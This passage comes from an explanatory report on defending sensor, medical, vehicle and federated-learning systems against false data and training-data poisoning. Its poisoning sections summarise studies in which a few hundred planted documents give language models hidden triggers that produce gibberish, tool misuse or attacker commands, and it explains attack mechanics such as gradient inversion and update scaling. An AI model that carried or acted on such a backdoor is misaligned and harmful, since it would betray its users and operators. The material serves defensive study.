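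The experiment used one simulated adult, a simulated insulin pump and one 60-gram meal, repeated three times. A real patient might notice symptoms and do a finger-prick test, or might be asleep. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a false reading can change the dose but little evidence about how badly it would hurt patients.

### A model of one patient's normal readings

A device with few sensors can compare each reading with a prediction. A Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for doing this, predicts the next value and then corrects the prediction with the measurement:

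estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction)

*K* is the weight given to the reading, between 0 and 1. It equals *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* that of the sensor. For example, if the predicted pulse is 70, the reading is 80, *P* = 1 and *R* = 4, then *K* is 0.2 and the estimate is 72. The gap of 10 beats between reading and prediction is about 4.5 times its standard deviation, √(1 + 4), which is a reason to suspect the reading.

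Alkhammash, Ghaleb and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT*, used this method on recordings of eight signals from one person, including pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate. A neural network learned the person's normal patterns and predicted the readings. A second, smaller network examined runs of 30 gaps between predicted and actual readings for signs of an attack, such as a steady drift or two related signals moving apart.

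The detector caught 97.3 per cent of the data windows that contained an attack and raised false alarms on 3.6 per cent of the normal ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 94.3 per cent. The same classifier without the personal model scored 54.6 per cent. A simple threshold on the gaps, similar to the one in a grid control room, raised false alarms on 99.5 per cent of normal windows.

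In one of the five simulated attacks, the attacker had a copy of the prediction network and replaced the real readings with the network's predictions plus a constant offset, to keep the gaps between readings and predictions small. The detector still caught these attacks consistently, probably because the offset left a lasting trace in the gaps.

This is encouraging, but the attacker did not try to fool the second network, which had trained on examples of the same five attacks. Alkhammash and colleagues concede that someone with complete access to the patient's model could in theory produce undetectable readings, but they consider this beyond practical attackers. That assumption is weaker when the model runs on a phone alongside other apps.

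False alarms also matter more outside the laboratory. Attacks made up more than a quarter of the test windows, so most alarms were correct. As an invented but more realistic example, suppose a monitor checks 288 separate windows a day for one patient, and one window in 1,000 contains an attack. It would raise about 10 false alarms a day, and fewer than 3 alarms in 100 would be real. The problem grows with the size of the fleet, as a later section explains.

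Published scores can also overstate how well a detector works because researchers often shuffle their recordings before dividing them into training and test data, which puts almost identical moments in both. When Hoque and colleagues tested their grid detector on later data instead, its average F1 score fell from 96 to 88 per cent. Alkhammash and colleagues largely avoided this problem by keeping their data in continuous blocks, but they tested the model on the same person whose data had trained it. Nobody yet knows how well the method works for other patients or against real attackers.

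### Misleading a car's cameras and lidar

Cameras and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) record whatever is in front of a car, so an attacker can falsify their data without touching the vehicle. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews physical tests of such attacks. In one, Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h speed limit sign, and the recognition model classified it as 80 km/h. The camera correctly recorded a real patch of light and the error was in the model's classification, so no check on the camera or its connection would have found it.

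Other attacks make a car detect things that aren't there. Wang and colleagues designed posters that blend into the road surface and make camera systems report an obstacle there, and confirmed the effect in physical tests. Yang and colleagues 3D-printed shapes that detection models classified as vehicles when a lidar scanned them. A car that reacts to a false obstacle may brake hard with traffic behind it.

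Car makers often combine cameras with lidar so that one sensor can correct the other. This helps against a false object that only one of them detects. Hallyburton and colleagues found a way around this defense that resembles the attack on the grid. A single camera measures an object's direction much more accurately than its distance. An attacker can therefore add false lidar points in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight to it. Both sensors still detect a car in the same direction, but the system may compute the wrong distance. They tested the attack on three lidar-only systems and on five models that combined lidar with cameras.

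### Comparing the defences

The delivery company from earlier sections can apply the simplest defence, a physical limit, to its charging data. An 11-kilowatt charger can't deliver more than 22 kilowatt-hours in two hours, so the server can reject any higher figure. But a driver with a battery warranty claim wants the battery to look worn and would report too little energy, which this limit doesn't catch. The company can also compare the car's figure with the charger's own meter, which the driver doesn't control. Some energy turns into heat during charging, so the two figures never match exactly. The company has to allow for that loss, and the driver can still under-report by a small amount within the allowance.

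| Defence | What gets past it | Common cause of false alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits on values and rates of change | False values within the normal range | Equipment upgrades that nobody recorded | Very little |
| Redundant sensors | Control of most of the sensors, or of a phone or server they share | Ordinary sensor error | Extra hardware, and for glucose a second sensor under the skin |
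| Cross-checks between devices | Changing many devices together, for instance through their maker's back end | Real local differences, such as a cloud over one street | Access to other owners' data |
| Learned models of normal behaviour | Slow changes; false values that look normal; an attacker with a copy of the model | Real changes, such as illness or a new routine | Clean training data and regular retraining |

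Comparing redundant sensors can reveal false readings, but reducing false alarms makes attacks easier to hide. A patient might wear two glucose sensors, each with a typical random error of 10 per cent (an invented figure). If the pump's software raises an alarm whenever they differ by more than 20 per cent, it will do so in about 16 per cent of comparisons, or 45 times a day with a comparison every five minutes. Raising the limit to 40 per cent cuts this to about one or two a day, but an attacker could then add 30 per cent to one sensor's readings and usually go unnoticed. If the two sensors disagree, a third sensor or a finger-prick test is needed to tell which is wrong.

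Cross-checks between devices work well for rooftop solar panels because neighbouring panels get similar sunlight. If one inverter reports three times as much power per panel as those around it, the operator can leave it out of the national estimate until someone has investigated. This matters because each sampled reading represents many other installations. The check fails if the attacker changes the readings of all the neighbouring inverters together. The attack in *Deceiving Flexibility* does something similar with cars, keeping the fleet's overall pattern close to what the grid operator expects.

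Learned models can catch subtler attacks, but their benefit depends on how tightly they fit normal behaviour. Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026), in *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids*, calculated the worst attack that could evade various detectors in a simulated grid. Learned limits reduced its effect by 15.5 to 55 per cent compared with a fixed rule, and stopped attackers from triggering the relays that disconnect equipment when the grid's frequency gets too high. Some harmful attack remained possible in every case. The remaining risk depended on how wide the learned limits were, not on which type of model produced them. Narrower limits would leave attackers less room but raise more false alarms. A learned model also absorbs any false readings in its training data, which the next section discusses.

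Operators can combine the defences, since each fails in a different way. If four independent checks each have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, at least one will raise an alarm in about 3.9 per cent of cases without an attack. Requiring alarms from at least two checks cuts that to about 0.06 per cent, but misses any attack that only one check can detect. A sensible compromise is to record every alarm for later review, and act immediately when two checks raise an alarm or a reading breaks a firm physical limit.

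The operator also has to decide what happens to a suspicious reading. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart monitor that calculates a trust score for its input. When the score is too low, the monitor still reports its diagnosis but marks it as untrusted, so the doctor can order another test. No doctor checks each result from an insulin pump, so its software needs a safe dose to fall back on.

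Deleting too many suspicious readings leaves part of the grid unobserved, because a grid estimator needs enough independent meters to determine every angle. An attacker who couldn't pass off false readings as true may be satisfied with that. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* warns that a physical attack on the unobserved part could then go unnoticed. Spare protected meters are therefore useful even in a grid that already has the minimum number, because staff can discard a doubtful reading without losing the angle it helped to determine.

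## Keeping poisoned data out of central training

Some false readings will get past every check on the sensors. Once a model has trained on them, their influence is hard to remove, so an operator that trains centrally also needs checks between the data store and the training job.

### How telemetry becomes training data

The delivery company's battery model learns from examples. Each example pairs charging readings with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Here the label is whether the battery failed within six months, and the company takes it from its workshop's repair notes. Staff choose which vans and months to include, and a program cuts the records into examples. If there are too few failures, staff may add synthetic examples. They keep some examples for testing and train the model on the rest.

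An attacker can interfere at most of these steps. A driver can under-report the energy a battery takes in. A mechanic can record healthy batteries as failed, which would teach the model that normal charging is a sign of wear. Someone with access to the data store can delete the records of real failures. Drivers who repeatedly force cars to brake hard at one junction affect only which samples are collected, because the resulting readings and labels are all true.

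A forecasting model needs no human labels, because the readings that came next serve as the answers. This gives each false reading more influence. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, studied models that read 12 past values and predict the next 12. Training moves this window along the record one step at a time, so a single reading appears in 24 examples, 12 times in the input and 12 times in the answer.

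### Lower accuracy or a hidden trigger

Some attackers want to make the model less accurate overall. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates attackers who raise a random share of a power company's past demand figures. A model trained on those figures tends to forecast too much demand, which can be expensive. The company has a fair chance of noticing, because the forecasts are wrong on ordinary days.

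A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until the trigger appears. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested a model that learned to drive by copying recorded demonstrations. The attack added a small red patch to 5 per cent of the frames labelled "gas", or 2.31 per cent of the whole dataset. The trained model still scored well in ordinary driving, but the patch made it accelerate almost every time. The attack didn't change any labels, so a reviewer looking for wrong ones would have found none.

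The trigger can also be an everyday object. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a model that predicts the next few seconds of road video for a car's planning software. The poisoned samples taught the model to leave out a delivery rider in a yellow helmet. The attack worked on the video model in 92.5 per cent of tests and on the car's planned path in 86.2 per cent. Planning on ordinary scenes stayed about as accurate as before. A rider in blue also triggered the wrong path in 24.6 per cent of tests, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4 per cent. Testers who try many variations of ordinary scenes may therefore find such a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger.

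### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on poisoning language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets.

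The backdoor failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (short pieces of text), or 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, so collecting more clean data would not have weakened it.

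Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) partly addresses this with 161 training runs intended to make a model with about 4 billion weights misuse its software tools. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data.

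Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives the further training, on clean data, that turns a language model into an assistant. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training text, more than 200 times the amount in 250 documents. With the more effective trigger, their largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it did so for 10.5 per cent. Some attacks still succeeded with 0.0005 per cent of the text poisoned, about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 2025 experiment.

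The number 250 does not transfer directly to a model of battery wear or blood glucose. A document in the study had 1,680 tokens on average, whereas an example in a sensor model may have 24 numbers. The study's trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so the clean data did not contradict it, while a trigger made of plausible glucose values may also occur in clean records with correct outcomes, which would contradict the poisoned ones. A model probably learns to produce gibberish more easily than a forecast that is wrong in a particular way. A sensor model may also have only a few thousand weights, and companies often run the same data through it many times, which repeats every poisoned example. Some of these differences would raise the number and others would lower it.

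Experiments on sensor data don't settle the question, because they usually poison a fixed share of the data. Nguyen and colleagues poisoned 3 per cent of the time points in 30 per cent of the variables. In a year of five-minute readings, 3 per cent is about 3,150 time points. To estimate how much poisoned data it would take to backdoor its own model, an operator can poison a copy of its training data on an isolated machine and increase the amount until a test backdoor works.

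### The estimate for health care

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI, and that attacks typically succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. The researchers drew these figures from 41 studies and applied them to eight hypothetical scenarios. They did not attack a hospital system or document an attack on one.

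The underlying experiments took place under laboratory conditions. The range for image-recognition models comes mainly from standard collections of ordinary photographs, with some medical images. Abtahi and colleagues also list 250 to 500 samples for language models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights, the same sizes as in the October 2025 study, but credit the figure to a 2023 paper on a different stage of training. The synthesis is therefore good evidence that small numbers of samples can be enough for several kinds of model, but weak evidence about how many an attacker would need in a particular hospital. The estimate that detection would take 6 to 12 months rests on expert judgement.

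The analysis of who could carry out such an attack is more useful to a hospital. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators add records to training data as part of their jobs, so they could poison it without breaking into anything. People outside the hospital could also poison it through wearables and home monitors.

### When synthetic data spreads the damage

Developers with too little data often use a generator, a model that produces new examples resembling the real ones. Some researchers have suggested that this cleans a dataset, because the generator copies common features and ignores unusual ones. Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, tested this idea with car lidar in mind, but they used computer-designed 3D objects rather than scans from a real road.

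The classifier trained on 3,000 files, 1,500 for each of the two kinds of object it had to distinguish. The attackers deleted a random half of the points from some files of one kind and kept the correct labels. In one set-up, the classifier trained directly on these files. In the other, a generator trained on them first, and the classifier learned the poisoned kind from the generator's output. The 600 clean test files stayed the same.

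| Poisoning rate | Extra missed objects, direct training | Extra missed objects, generated data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 6.4 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 2.8 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 5.8 per cent | 17.6 per cent |

These percentages are shares of all 600 test files, but only 300 showed the target object. At the highest poisoning rate, the classifier trained on generated data therefore missed about 106 more of those 300 objects (35 per cent), while the directly trained classifier missed about 35 more (12 per cent).

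The generator made the damage worse, though this result comes from one type of generator and two kinds of object. Lazrag and colleagues discuss backdoors but measured only lost accuracy. Outsiders would struggle to poison 40 per cent of a car maker's data, but the gap was already large with 10 per cent of the data poisoned, which is a good reason to check data before a generator uses it.

### Provenance records

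The other defences depend on knowing where each example came from. A provenance record, which tracks the source of data and any changes to it, could list the device that signed the reading, its software version, the event that caused the upload, the person who added the label and every program that changed the values. The record for a synthetic example should identify its generator and the data used to train that generator. The company should store these records where the people who supply data can't edit them.

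Provenance records can make a small attack easier to detect. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hospital that adds 250 poisoned samples to a pool in which 50 institutions each contribute 20,000. They consider the attack invisible to statistical checks because the poisoned samples are only 0.025 per cent of the pool. But those samples are 1.25 per cent of that hospital's own contribution, so an analyst who compares hospitals has a better chance of noticing that one is unusual.

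Records of who added each label also allow spot checks. Suppose a contractor labels 10,000 images, deliberately mislabels 250, and makes honest mistakes on 1 per cent of the others. If a second person relabels a random 2 per cent, they should find about seven errors, five of them deliberate, compared with about two for an honest contractor. The check fails if the attacker leaves the labels unchanged, as in the experiment with the red patch.

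Like a signature, a provenance record can't show that a sensor on a genuine device has been manipulated, so a backdoor can still get through. A company that accepts only data with complete records may also lose valid readings from older devices that can't sign anything, leaving the patients or places that rely on them out of the training data. In health care, provenance records can identify people. Abtahi and colleagues note that many institutions avoid analysing patterns across patients for fear of breaking privacy rules, even where the law allows such analysis for security.

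### A limit on each device's share

The operator can also cap how many examples each device contributes. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts by spammers, between late November 2017 and early 2018, to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Bursztein recommends limiting the number of examples each user can supply, or giving each further example from the same user less weight.

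If an attacker needs *N* poisoned examples and the operator accepts at most *c* from each device, the attacker has to control at least *N*/*c* devices. Suppose, borrowing the language-model figure only for illustration, that *N* is 250. A cap of 50 means that the attacker needs 5 compromised devices, and a cap of 1 means 250. For an invented fleet of 2,000 vans, the choices look like this:

| Cap per van | Vans needed for 250 examples | Vans needed for 1,000 examples | Most examples the company can use |
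|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 25 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 250 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The strictest cap forces the attacker to control an eighth of the fleet, but it may leave too few battery failures to train a useful model. If one example in 100 comes from a battery that later failed, 2,000 examples include only about 20 failures. A cap of 10 could also remove most records of charging in severe cold if nearly all of them come from two vans that work in the mountains. The company could allow such vans a higher cap for cold-weather sessions and check those sessions by hand.

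The cap has to apply to finished training examples rather than to readings, because with the forecasting window described earlier, 50 false readings spaced far enough apart could produce 1,200 poisoned examples. It should cover each owner as well as each device, since one customer may own 300 vans. An attacker inside the back end can also get around the caps by attributing false examples to many vans, unless the company checks each van's signature again before training.

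A determined attacker can recruit more people. Abtahi and colleagues imagine someone paying 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months, at a total cost of 20,000 to 200,000 dollars. They give this scenario low confidence and know of no precedent. The scenario suggests that a cap makes poisoning more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

### Quarantine

New data should be held in a separate store before any training job can read it, so that other evidence has time to arrive. Within a month, the delivery company may receive the electricity bill for its chargers, a workshop report or a recall notice for a faulty sensor. The delay also means the model adapts later, and a month is too long for a system that retrains a car's vision model on its most recent images.

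Software can look for suspicious samples, but current filters work poorly on telemetry. Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 existing backdoor defences to forecasting models, and the three that filter out suspicious samples before training did little good. When an attacker alters only some of the variables, most of each sample stays unchanged, which hides the altered part.

In one test on road traffic data, the triggered forecasts missed the attacker's target by 14.2 on average without any defence. A good defence makes this gap larger, but with the three filters it was only 14.0 to 15.2. Repairing the model after training helped somewhat, but required data that the operator already knew to be clean. The study's new method judges each variable separately, starts training on the most trustworthy parts of the data and gradually adds more. It widened the gap to 39.3 and raised the error on ordinary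 forecasts only from 17.6 to 18.0. The attackers in this test had not designed their poison to evade this method.

A filter's false alarms matter as much as the poisoned data it catches. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) uses large language models to find wrong labels in motion data from wearables. The experiments tested the models only on poisoned samples, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

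Suppose a training set of one million examples includes 250 poisoned ones, and a filter flags 90 per cent of the poisoned examples and 1 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 225 poisoned examples and about 10,000 clean ones, so only 2.2 per cent of the flagged examples are poisoned, and it misses 25 poisoned ones. If the company deletes everything the filter flags, it loses mostly clean data, and probably the rarest kinds, because filters flag unusual examples.

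This problem is serious for cars. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used image-generation software to add natural-looking triggers to road images. A trigger such as an oddly coloured traffic cone or a patch of mud can make the model misplace the lanes or miss them. A filter that removed every image with an odd cone would also remove the valid images that teach a car to handle such cones. Staff should therefore inspect a sample of the flagged data and return valid examples to the training set.

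### A protected test set

Companies often test a model on a random part of the data they collected for training. If someone poisoned that data, the test set is poisoned too, and a model that learned the false pattern will score well. Bursztein recommends a "golden" dataset of carefully chosen normal cases and known attacks, with tests that every new model has to pass before release. Companies should keep this dataset under separate accounts and not let any automatic process add fleet data to it.

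Such a test can catch a general loss of accuracy, but it will usually miss a backdoor because its data don't include the trigger. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard ability tests after the first stage of training, and the clean model averaged 58.3 per cent. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) measured its backdoors using a second test set that included the trigger, which the experimenters knew because they had chosen it.

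The operator can only guess at triggers, for instance by testing unusual but possible combinations of readings, but it can add any it finds to the protected set. An old test set can also lead the operator to reject a good model. If the company buys vans with a new battery type, a model that has correctly learned their charging pattern may do slightly worse on the old vans. The operator should therefore report test results separately for each battery type and have staff add verified examples of new equipment to the test set.

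### Comparison with the previous model

The company can also run the new model alongside the old one on the same live readings, without acting on the new model's output. Bursztein calls this a dark launch. If the output changes suddenly between the two models for one kind of van or one group of patients, the company has reason to check the training data behind the change. Abtahi and colleagues propose a similar comparison for radiology, using several earlier versions and models from other suppliers, but nobody has yet tested their system in a clinic.

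The comparison misses a backdoor if the trigger never occurs during the trial, or if the old model has the same backdoor, which is a particular risk with incremental training. It can also miss gradual poisoning. If each monthly release may raise the estimated wear by up to 1 per cent, the estimate can rise by 12.7 per cent in a year without any release exceeding the limit. The company should also compare each new model with one from a year or more earlier.

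A large change in a model's outputs can be an improvement. For example, a model that has just learned to recognise a rare battery fault will give different results from its predecessor for batteries with that fault. The two models' outputs don't show which is right, so staff can inspect a few of the vans to find out.

### Approval before release

As a last check, two people, at least one of whom did not build the model, decide whether to approve it. They should see where the data came from, which devices or owners reached the cap, what the quarantine removed, and how the model performed on the protected test and compared with earlier versions. The company should hash the training data when it leaves quarantine and store that hash with the model's hash in the approval record, so that it can detect any examples added later.

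Reviewers can't find a backdoor by reading the weights, so they will approve a poisoned model if every report looks normal. They may also reject a sound model because its results look unfamiliar, leaving the company with one that performs badly in rare conditions. When they reject a model, they should record which result led them to do so, so that developers can check whether the unusual data behind it was false or only rare.

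## Protecting federated training

A company that trains its model centrally can hold back suspicious data and inspect it. In federated learning, the server never receives the training data, so staff can't check it for false readings or wrong labels and have to judge the model updates the devices send instead. Those updates carry traces of private data, which is a reason to hide them from staff too.

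### One training round on a phone keyboard

Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented example. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates the proof of concept to 2017. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a round of training worked.

The server sends the current model, a small network of 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, to phones that are charging and on an unmetered connection. Each phone splits its owner's typing into batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. Its update is the final weights minus the starting weights. The phone shrinks the update if it is too large, then sends it to the server. Once at least 6,500 phones have reported, the server averages their updates, adds random noise and applies the result to the shared model.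 Google tests and releases a model after several thousand such rounds.

Engineers call the averaging step federated averaging:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *Δ*ₖ

Here *w*ₜ is the list of weights at the start of round *t*, *Δ*ₖ is the update from phone *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of examples that phone trained on, and *n* is the total for all phones in the round. If a round has two phones, and one with 100 examples raises a weight by 0.4 while the other with 300 examples raises it by 0.8, the shared weight rises by 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.7.

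The server can't check *n*ₖ, so a phone could falsely report a million examples and dominate the average. Gboard's method avoids this by giving every phone the same weight.

### What an update reveals

Gradient inversion is the recovery of training data from an update. The gradient is the list of adjustments that would reduce the model's error fastest, and an update consists of one or more such adjustments.

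A tiny model shows how an attacker can recover private readings from changes to a model's weights. Suppose the model predicts a battery's temperature as *a* × 7 + *b* × 3 + *c*, where 7 and 3 are private readings and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights. Training changes *a* and *b* in proportion to the error times the matching reading, and changes *c* in proportion to the error alone. If the error is 2, the three changes are in the ratio 14:6:2. Anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the last to get 7 and 3.

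Averaging over several records makes this harder. If the battery also trains on a record with readings 1 and 5 and the same error, the division gives 4 and 4, which is the average of the two records and matches neither.

For larger models, an attacker can use the same kind of search that recovers inputs from split inference, but match updates instead of intermediate values:

*x̂* = arg minₓ *d*(*g*(*x*), *u*)

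Here *u* is the update the attacker saw, *g*(*x*) is the update a guessed record *x* would produce, and *d* measures the difference between them.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested this search on images in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. Their attacker was an honest-but-curious server, which follows the procedure but studies everything it receives, and it already had the correct labels. They judge reconstruction improbable with modern image models, even when a device trains on a single image. Only one of three models that locate objects in a picture was vulnerable, and only when the devices trained in a mode meant for inference.

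They did not test servers that tamper with the model, or attackers who have a generator trained on similar data. They also leave open whether their conclusions apply to other kinds of data. This matters for telemetry, which is mostly tables of numbers. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such tables in *No More Guessing*, with a malicious server that chooses the weights it sends out. The server recovered exact records, including the value the model was learning to predict, even from large batches. It could also confirm which reconstructions were correct, something earlier attacks on tables generally could not do.

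That attack needs devices that accept any weights without checking them and take a single training step on all their data, but Gboard phones take several steps. Valadi and colleagues point out that tampered models leave anomalies that devices can detect. A manufacturer could also sign each round's model, publish its hash and have devices refuse any other, so that the server can't secretly send one customer a different version. The manufacturer should still treat updates as private data, because the research on tabular data is recent and attacks keep improving. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers have extended the attacks to large batches, to leakage that builds up over several rounds, and to language models.

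Uncertainty about this risk has already affected a medical project in which two Swedish health care providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The country's privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project ended without an extension. Valadi and colleagues report that the regulatory climate in Sweden has since become more favourable, provided that projects assess their specific risks.

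### How one participant can move the average

Suppose a manufacturer trains a charging model on ten home batteries. In one round, nine honest batteries each send an update that raises a weight by 1, and an attacker's battery sends one that raises it by 11. The average increase is (9 × 1 + 11)/10 = 2, so a single battery has doubled the change.

An attacker who controls one participant can set the average to any value by scaling that participant's update. If the other nine participants each send 1, for example, the attacker can make the average 5 by sending 41. A larger fleet doesn't prevent this by itself, because with 6,500 participants the attacker can still raise the average from 1 to 2 by sending 6,501.

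Clipping limits how far one device can move the average. A full update is a list of numbers, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the length exceeds a limit *C*, the device or server multiplies every number by *C* divided by the length, shortening the update without changing its direction. With a limit of 2, the attacker's 11 becomes 2 and the average falls to 1.1. In a round with *m* participants, a clipped update can add at most *C*/*m* to the average. For a British English Gboard model, *C* was 5 and *m* was 6,500.

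Robust aggregation rules replace the average of the devices' updates with something less sensitive to extreme values. The median takes the middle value for each weight. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates, picks the one closest to its nearest neighbours and discards the others.

### Honest minorities

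Now suppose there is no attacker, but three of the ten batteries are in a cold climate, where batteries charge differently. Those three send 3 and the other seven send 1. The average is 1.6 and the median is 1, so using the median discards the cold-climate batteries' values just as it discarded the attacker's.

| Rule | One attacker sends 11, nine send 1 | Three cold-climate batteries send 3, seven send 1 | What the rule needs |
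|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 1.6 | Only honest participants |
| Average after clipping at 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Few attackers, and a limit that suits honest updates |
| Median | 1 | 1 | An honest majority with similar updates |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest value | 1 | 1.5 | No more attackers than values dropped at each end |
| Krum | 1 | 1 | Far fewer attackers than honest participants, and honest updates close together |

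Three attackers who agreed to each send an update of 3 would produce the same numbers as the three cold-climate batteries. A rule based only on these updates cannot distinguish the two cases, so a rule that blocks the attackers also prevents the model from learning about cold weather.

The manufacturer can use other information, such as where it installed each battery, to train separate models for different climates. Google similarly divides Gboard phones into populations by language and location. In a cold-climate group of three honest batteries, the median is 3. However, if two of the three were attackers, they would be a majority, whereas two attackers were a fifth of the original ten.

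Smaller groups of devices also weaken privacy, because each device takes part more often. Xu and colleagues calculate that with about a million phones and 6,500 used per round, a phone's turns can be at most 153 rounds apart. Over 3,000 rounds, each phone would take part about 20 times.

### Attacks that stay within the normal range

Honest updates always differ a little, and attackers can hide within that spread. Suppose eight honest batteries send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Their average and median are both 1. Two attackers each send 1.4, matching the highest honest value.

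The average rises to 1.08 and the median to 1.15. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end gives about 1.12. Both robust rules do worse than the plain average here because the attackers' values look normal and push the middle of the list upward. A shift of this size in every round could eventually move the model far from where honest training would have led.

### Hiding each update in a total

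Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the sum of many updates without access to any individual update. In a simplified version, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose devices A, B and C have updates 1, 1 and 11. A and B share the number 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 7. The server receives these values:

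- A sends 1 + 50 + 20 = 71.
- B sends 1 − 50 + 7 = −42.
- C sends 11 − 20 − 7 = −16.

The total is 13, the same as 1 + 1 + 11, because the secret numbers cancel out. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders, like hours on a clock, so that each masked value looks random. They also need a way to finish if a phone disconnects partway through.

Secure aggregation protects a device only if enough of the others are honest. In a group of three devices, a server that controlled two could subtract their updates from the total and read the third's. Xu and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server. They used secure aggregation for two of more than twenty Gboard models.

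The sum of participants' updates can also reveal information about one person. If a rare word appears in the shared model only when a certain person takes part, hiding that person's update doesn't hide the word.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. A training procedure has this property if, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's data and for any set of possible results:

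P(result with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the person) + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The number δ is a tiny allowance for that protection to fail. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone took part in training. With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, seeing the trained model can raise that estimate to at most 73 per cent.

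Gboard achieves such a guarantee by clipping each phone's update and adding noise to the total. For the British English model, each whole update was clipped to a length of at most 5, and the noise added to every weight had a standard deviation of 35, so nobody can reliably detect one phone's contribution. The model still learns because patterns shared by thousands of phones add up over many rounds, while the noise tends to cancel out.

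The guarantee also depends on how often each phone takes part, so Google used a timer on each phone to limit it to one contribution every 24 hours, and in later training one every six days. The noise must also be added honestly. In Gboard's earlier system the server added it, and phone owners had no way to check.

Clipping and noise also weaken attacks on the model, but only when there are few attackers. A thousand phones could together shift the total by 5,000 in one direction, far more than the noise. The noise can also hide the updates of a small honest group, such as people who type in a rare dialect.

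### Checking updates that nobody may read

Secure aggregation conflicts with robust aggregation. The server in the earlier example sees only the total of 13, so it can't tell that one device sent 11. Robust methods such as medians, trimmed means and Krum need the individual values.

Gboard clipped each model update on the phone before masking it. This works if the phone runs Google's genuine software, but a modified phone can skip the clipping without the server detecting it.

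A device can instead attach a zero-knowledge proof, which is cryptographic evidence that its hidden update is within the limit and reveals nothing else. The server could then reject the 11 without reading it. The proofs take extra computing power, which is limited on a phone or small sensor, and an attacker who sends 2 would still pass the check.

Another option is to add up the updates in small groups and take the median of the groups' averages. If the manufacturer divides its ten batteries into five pairs, the pair with the attacker averages 6, the other four average 1 and the median is 1. Each device's update is less private, because a server that controls one battery in a pair can work out the other's update. Larger groups give more privacy, but each attacker then spoils the contributions of more honest batteries.

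Protected hardware is a third way to secure federated training. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, mention Intel's OpenFL, which can train inside isolated parts of the participants' processors. The server checks which code produced an update before accepting it, so a participant can't scale the update afterwards but can still feed the genuine code false data. Meta's Papaya system uses isolated hardware on the server to combine the updates. Such hardware could also compare individual updates without showing them to Meta's staff, and release only the combined result.

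### Google's move to sealed servers

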